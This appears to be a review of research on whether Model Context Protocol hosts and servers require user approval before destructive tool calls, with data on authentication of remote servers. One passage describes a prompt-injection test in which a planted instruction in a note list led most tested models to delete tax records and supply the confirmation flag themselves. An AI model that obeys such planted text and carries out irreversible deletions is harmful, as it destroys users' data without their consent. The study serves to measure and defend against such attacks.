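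The Model Context Protocol's elicitation rules leave a similar gap on the server's side. They require a server to handle a host that fails to process its question, but do not specify whether the server should then go ahead or refuse.

Each side can therefore assume that the other asks for approval. Yao and colleagues quote the developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, who turned off the server's own confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". The makers of development kits, the libraries programmers use to build agents, leave approval to whoever writes the application. Either assumption is reasonable on its own, but a QGIS server connected to an agent built with such a kit may have no approval step.

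### What servers do before a destructive call

Yao and colleagues measured both sides by reading source code. For the servers, they selected the 200 most-starred of 17,554 suitable GitHub repositories in the official registry, plus 800 others at random. They called a tool destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. They sampled 366 of the flagged tools for closer reading and found that 269 were destructive.

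| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't show the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. The split between "nothing" and "a label" is much less certain, because the interval for "nothing" alone runs from 43% to 88%.

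One model from OpenAI and one from Google independently labelled every sampled tool, and a model from Anthropic decided the cases where their labels differed. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. They agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58 of the 60, and about whether the tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labelled a tool destructive when the people considered its action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The models therefore seem to overcount destructive tools slightly but rarely mislabel the type of confirmation.

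A bigger weakness is that the rule-based program failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools in a check of 40 repositories. Yao and colleagues added the missed tools to their estimate, so the 90% figure relies heavily on those 40 repositories, though not on any single one. Leaving out any one repository with missed tools moves the figure only to between 87% and 91%.

Confirmations that a model can supply itself offer less protection than they appear to. Typically, the tool refuses to act until the call includes "confirm=true", which the model can add. Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server that stored notes. The user asked an agent to list the notes and delete an old draft, and the list contained a planted instruction to delete the tax records too. The researchers ran the test on four development kits, with approval at its default setting. Four of five low-cost models deleted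 the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Even when the planted text didn't mention the confirmation, models that tried the deletion supplied it and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts.

Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, which lets a server ask a person a question. In 19 of them, 168 tools ask by default before doing something destructive, but 130 of those tools still run if the host can't show the question. Of these 130, 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and 30 run without any confirmation.

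### What hosts do before they pass it on

Yao and colleagues studied 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were development kits. An AI coding agent traced how each one handles an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of them and reached the same result every time. The human audit covered the server labels and not these traces, but the researchers also ran seven of the hosts, and the approval behaviour matched what the agents had found in the code.

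Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default. Seven, including Gemini CLI, Zed and the VS Code editor, prompt the user before ordinary tool calls. Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to determine whether to prompt. Qwen Code started as a copy of Gemini CLI but has replaced the prompt with an automatic reviewer.

All 16 development kits are among the 32. Twelve of the kits do let programmers add approval. Seven have a dedicated setting that is off by default, and five have a general hook, which runs the programmer's own code before each call. Even a dedicated setting may not work as expected. In January 2026, Agno, which makes one of these kits, announced in *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026) that its confirmation setting "now correctly applies" to MCP tools, which implies that it hadn't before.

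An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), covered far more applications in less depth. The researchers searched GitHub for open-source programs that connect to MCP servers, dropped those with fewer than ten stars, and had a model sort the rest, which left 1,723 applications. They developed their categories by hand on 50 of these and had a second model apply them to the whole set. When they checked 30 results themselves, about 96.5% of the labels were right.

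Of the applications studied, 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. Another 20% had neither an approval step nor a list of allowed servers or tools, so the model could call anything connected to the application.

In Yao and colleagues' sample, nine of the 25 applications (36%) have some check by default. The two figures are close partly by coincidence. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, which shows that one is available, whereas Yao and colleagues looked at how a fresh installation behaves. Majeed and colleagues' set also includes many small projects and tools for testing MCP itself.

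Two applications show why adopting the Model Context Protocol doesn't ensure that users approve tool calls. NextChat uses the official MCP library to talk to servers, but it passes the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it. ChatMCP's developers wrote their own connection code, and their application shows a dialog that the user must answer before any tool runs. The official library handles messages between host and server, so developers have to add the approval step themselves, which NextChat's developers didn't do.

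### Putting the two sides together

A call runs without approval only if neither the host nor the server requires it, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen by default. The call runs without enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, and in 74.9% of pairs when the development kits are included.

Whether users are asked for approval depends almost entirely on the host application. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and servers reduce that gap by only about three percentage points. Servers request approval through elicitation in 2.0% of all application-server pairs, request it by another route, such as a web page, in 0.9%, and refuse in 0.4%.

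The researchers then calculated what three changes would do for the 25 applications:

| Change | Destructive calls without approval | Destructive calls refused because the host can't show the question | Harmless tools that bring up a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's label marks it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
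| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would achieve little, because so few servers use it. Having every server refuse would stop unapproved calls but make most destructive tools unusable in most applications. Prompting by default works much better, and the 5.4% it misses are mainly tools that their developers wrongly labelled safe. The 5.4% figure covers only tools that the rule-based program flagged. If the tools the program missed were included, the share across all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6%.

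The drawback is that users would be asked many more questions. The last column covers only harmless tools that the rule-based program had classified as destructive, so the 82.6% isn't the share of all calls that would interrupt the user. The increase would still be large, and approval fatigue would probably cancel some of the gain.

Server developers could reduce prompts by labelling their harmless tools as read-only, but they now have little reason to label anything carefully. In 39 of the 41 hosts, marking a tool as destructive changes nothing, because the host either prompts anyway or never does. If hosts prompted for every unlabelled tool, developers who left out the labels would soon get complaints from users. The prospect of complaints would also tempt some developers to label a dangerous tool as safe.

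### The seven commercial applications

The shares above count every application equally, however many people use it. Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications (Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Junie, Kiro, LM Studio and Devin Desktop), which lowered the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%.

Adding the seven applications lowered the average from 60.7% to 47.5%, which is about as large a drop as seven applications could produce. The original 25 contribute 25 × 60.7 = 1,517.5 to the total, and all 32 contribute 32 × 47.5 = 1,520, so the seven add about 2.5, or an average of less than half a percentage point each. If their documentation is accurate, they hardly ever let a destructive call through unchecked by default.

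One likely reason is that five of the seven are coding tools. Three of the 11 open-source terminal agents and code editors have no approval step, compared with 13 of the 14 other open-source applications, which are mostly chat programs and workflow builders. Yao and colleagues list OpenHands, a coding agent, in the second group, but counting it with the coding tools barely changes the contrast. Makers of coding tools already needed a permission prompt for shell commands, so extending it to MCP calls took little work. If that is the reason, the protocol's recommendation may have had little influence.

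Approval for MCP calls depends more on the type of software than on its maker's general attitude to safety. The same company includes it in a finished product but leaves it out of a development kit. Google's Gemini CLI prompts before MCP calls, but Google's development kit doesn't. OpenAI's Codex CLI checks a tool's annotations, while its Agents SDK lets calls through. Microsoft's VS Code prompts, but three of Microsoft's kits don't. A company deals directly with the users of its finished products, whereas with a kit, another programmer stands between the company and the user.

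Having paying customers may also matter, because Claude Desktop and LM Studio aren't coding tools and still seem to ask users for approval. Two applications are too few to test this.

The result for the seven warrants caution because the researchers had to rely on the makers' documentation, which can differ from what a product does, as Michael and Roesner found with Claude's approval setting. The study's method also doesn't count calls that go to an automatic reviewer as unapproved, and such a reviewer is now Claude Code's default on several plans. So the seven may check nearly every destructive call without a person seeing each one.

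If most people use the big commercial products, the share of real calls that run unchecked could be far below 47.5%. The convention would then have spread among the companies that compete most directly with each other, but not among the many small projects that use the same protocol.

### Logging in to a remote server

Authentication is a useful comparison because it is also a safeguard, but it works between two programs. The operator of an MCP server on the internet has to decide who may connect. MCP's standard method is OAuth, which lets a user log in to a service and grant a program limited access without giving the program their password.

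*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol as making OAuth mandatory for connections over the web. The revision does specify OAuth as the method, but it makes authorization itself "OPTIONAL" and states that web-based servers that support it SHOULD follow the rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the current draft use the same wording, so an operator can leave out authentication entirely without breaking the specification.

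Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers, of which 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed token or key. They located candidates with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, and then contacted each one to confirm that it was a live MCP server. They also looked more closely at some of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one gave anybody access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

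Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found that a much higher share, 91.8% of 414 servers, lacked OAuth. The comparable figure in Zhou and colleagues' data is 69.55%, because servers protected by a fixed key also lack OAuth. The remaining difference may come from the samples. Padilla searched eleven sources in July 2026, including code-hosting sites, package registries and MCP directories, where people often publish experiments. Of the servers he confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. He also tested how servers behaved, which is easier when they don't require a login, so open servers may be overrepresented among the 414.

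Neither study covers servers on private company networks, which outsiders can't reach, or servers that run on the user's own computer, for which the specification advises against this OAuth process.

Using OAuth doesn't make a server secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample was not random because the researchers had to exclude 316 servers that were behind strict corporate access controls and may have been better protected. On the servers tested, the login worked, which is what a user notices, but the protection around it was faulty.

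### Rules that a connection needs

These results suggest that a rule spreads with a protocol when a host and a server can't work together without it. Adopters can leave out a rule that only protects the user, because the connection works just as well without it.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) provides the most direct test. Afsar randomly sampled 400 registry servers that install through npm, a common source of JavaScript packages, and run on the user's computer. He tried to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying passwords. Only 195 started and completed the opening exchange of messages, and together they offered 2,766 tools.

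Every tool had a valid description of its inputs in the format the specification requires. A host needs this description to tell the model how to call the tool. The optional annotations, which a host doesn't need, were missing from 58.8% of the tools. The loss of half the sample alone doesn't explain this difference, because a server with a faulty tool description could still complete the opening exchange and stay in the study. But the kind of server studied makes up less than a third of the registry, so the pattern may not hold for the rest.

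Adding the other measurements gives a broader test:

| Feature | Can a host and a server work together without it? | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid description of a tool's inputs | Not reliably | 100% of tools | Afsar |
| Tool annotations | Yes | 41.2% of tools | Afsar |
| Showing a server's questions to the user | Yes | 8 of 41 hosts by default | Yao and colleagues |
| Prompt before ordinary calls | Yes | 7 of 41 hosts by default | Yao and colleagues |
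| Shared name for the file that lists servers | Yes | 30.7% of applications with such a file use the commonest name | Majeed and colleagues |
| Lists that switch servers or tools on and off | Yes | 77.2% of applications | Majeed and colleagues |
| Logging | Yes | 90.8% of applications | Majeed and colleagues |

Developers haven't agreed on a common name for the file that lists an application's servers, presumably because each application reads only its own file. A common name would help security tools find out which servers an application uses, and it wouldn't annoy users. Its absence therefore helps to rule out the explanation that adopters leave out safety features because they annoy users.

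Elicitation shows that being part of the protocol isn't enough to make a feature spread. Like a tool call, it has its own message format, but a host can declare that it doesn't support elicitation and still connect to every server.

Logging and lists for switching tools on and off are very common even though connections work without them, so they don't fit the explanation. Developers want logs to find faults in their own programs, and users want to switch off tools they don't need. It seems a feature can spread either because the connection requires it or because somebody wants it for another reason. Neither reason applies to asking before a tool runs in a chat program whose developer would rather not interrupt the user.

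OAuth partly fits this pattern. A host without OAuth can't use a server that requires an OAuth login, so host makers have a reason to support it. Server operators have no matching reason, because a server without a login is easier to connect to. A company whose server reaches customers' accounts still needs to know who is calling, but the author of a demonstration server doesn't. The mixture of open, key-protected and OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found is roughly what these incentives would produce.

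A protocol can make a connection depend on a safeguard, as MCP does with PKCE, which protects against stolen login codes. The host creates a one-time secret at the start of the login and must present it at the end, so an intercepted code is useless on its own. Under the November 2025 rules, a host must refuse to continue if the login service doesn't advertise PKCE. An operator who leaves it out therefore loses the connection to every host that follows the rule.

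Yao and colleagues suggest something similar for approval. A host could declare that it obtains a person's consent before destructive calls, and a server could refuse calls from hosts that make no such declaration. At present, a server that requires its own confirmation from the user will refuse some calls the user has already approved in the host, because it can't detect that approval. If every destructive tool had this requirement, such refusals would make up 14.4% of pairs across the 41 hosts, and the declaration would prevent them.

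However, a host could make a false declaration, just as a server can mislabel a tool. Server developers would also have to be willing to refuse calls, which would make their servers less convenient. Unless the specification required refusal, stricter servers would probably lose users to less strict ones.

### Whether consent belongs in the protocol

Someone could accept all these figures and still argue that MCP is right to leave consent to applications, because a protocol defines messages, while the host has information about who the user is, what they asked for and whether anyone is at the screen. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without a user present, it refused every deletion because no one could approve it. Refusing is safe, but it would make many overnight jobs impossible. Requiring a prompt before every call would also rule out automatic reviewers.

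Firm wording might not change much. The OAuth rules contain many MUST requirements, yet all 119 tested servers still had flaws. MCP's maintainers can't inspect thousands of servers and hosts, and many of the developers who build them have no reputation to lose.

These are good arguments against requiring a particular dialog before every call, but they defend the current rules less well. Leaving consent to applications only works if the applications handle it, and 16 of the 25 open-source ones don't by default. The specification could assign responsibility without dictating the prompt's design. For example, it could require a server that needs an answer to refuse the call if it can't get one, or require a host to check destructive calls without specifying whether a person or a reviewer does it.

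The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also requires consent in other situations. Under its security guidance, a server that acts as a go-between for another online service MUST obtain the user's consent separately for each program that connects through it. The elicitation rules forbid a host to open a web link from a server without the user's explicit consent. However, the specification only advises a host to ask before a tool acts, even if the tool will delete a database.

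Rules of this kind can become stricter and spread to other standards. In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only recommended giving users a clear way to decline or cancel a server's question, but it now requires one. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for communication between agents and the applications that display them, bases its rules for these questions on MCP's and includes the same requirement. So far the agreement is only between the written standards, and most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined don't show such questions at all.

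The development kits may be the easiest place to change practice. Each one can pass its default on to many applications, and seven of the 16 already have an approval setting that their makers would only have to turn on by default. Programmers who run unattended jobs would then have to turn it off. Kit makers may resist even this, because an agent that stops to ask for permission in its first demonstration looks worse than a rival that finishes the task without asking.
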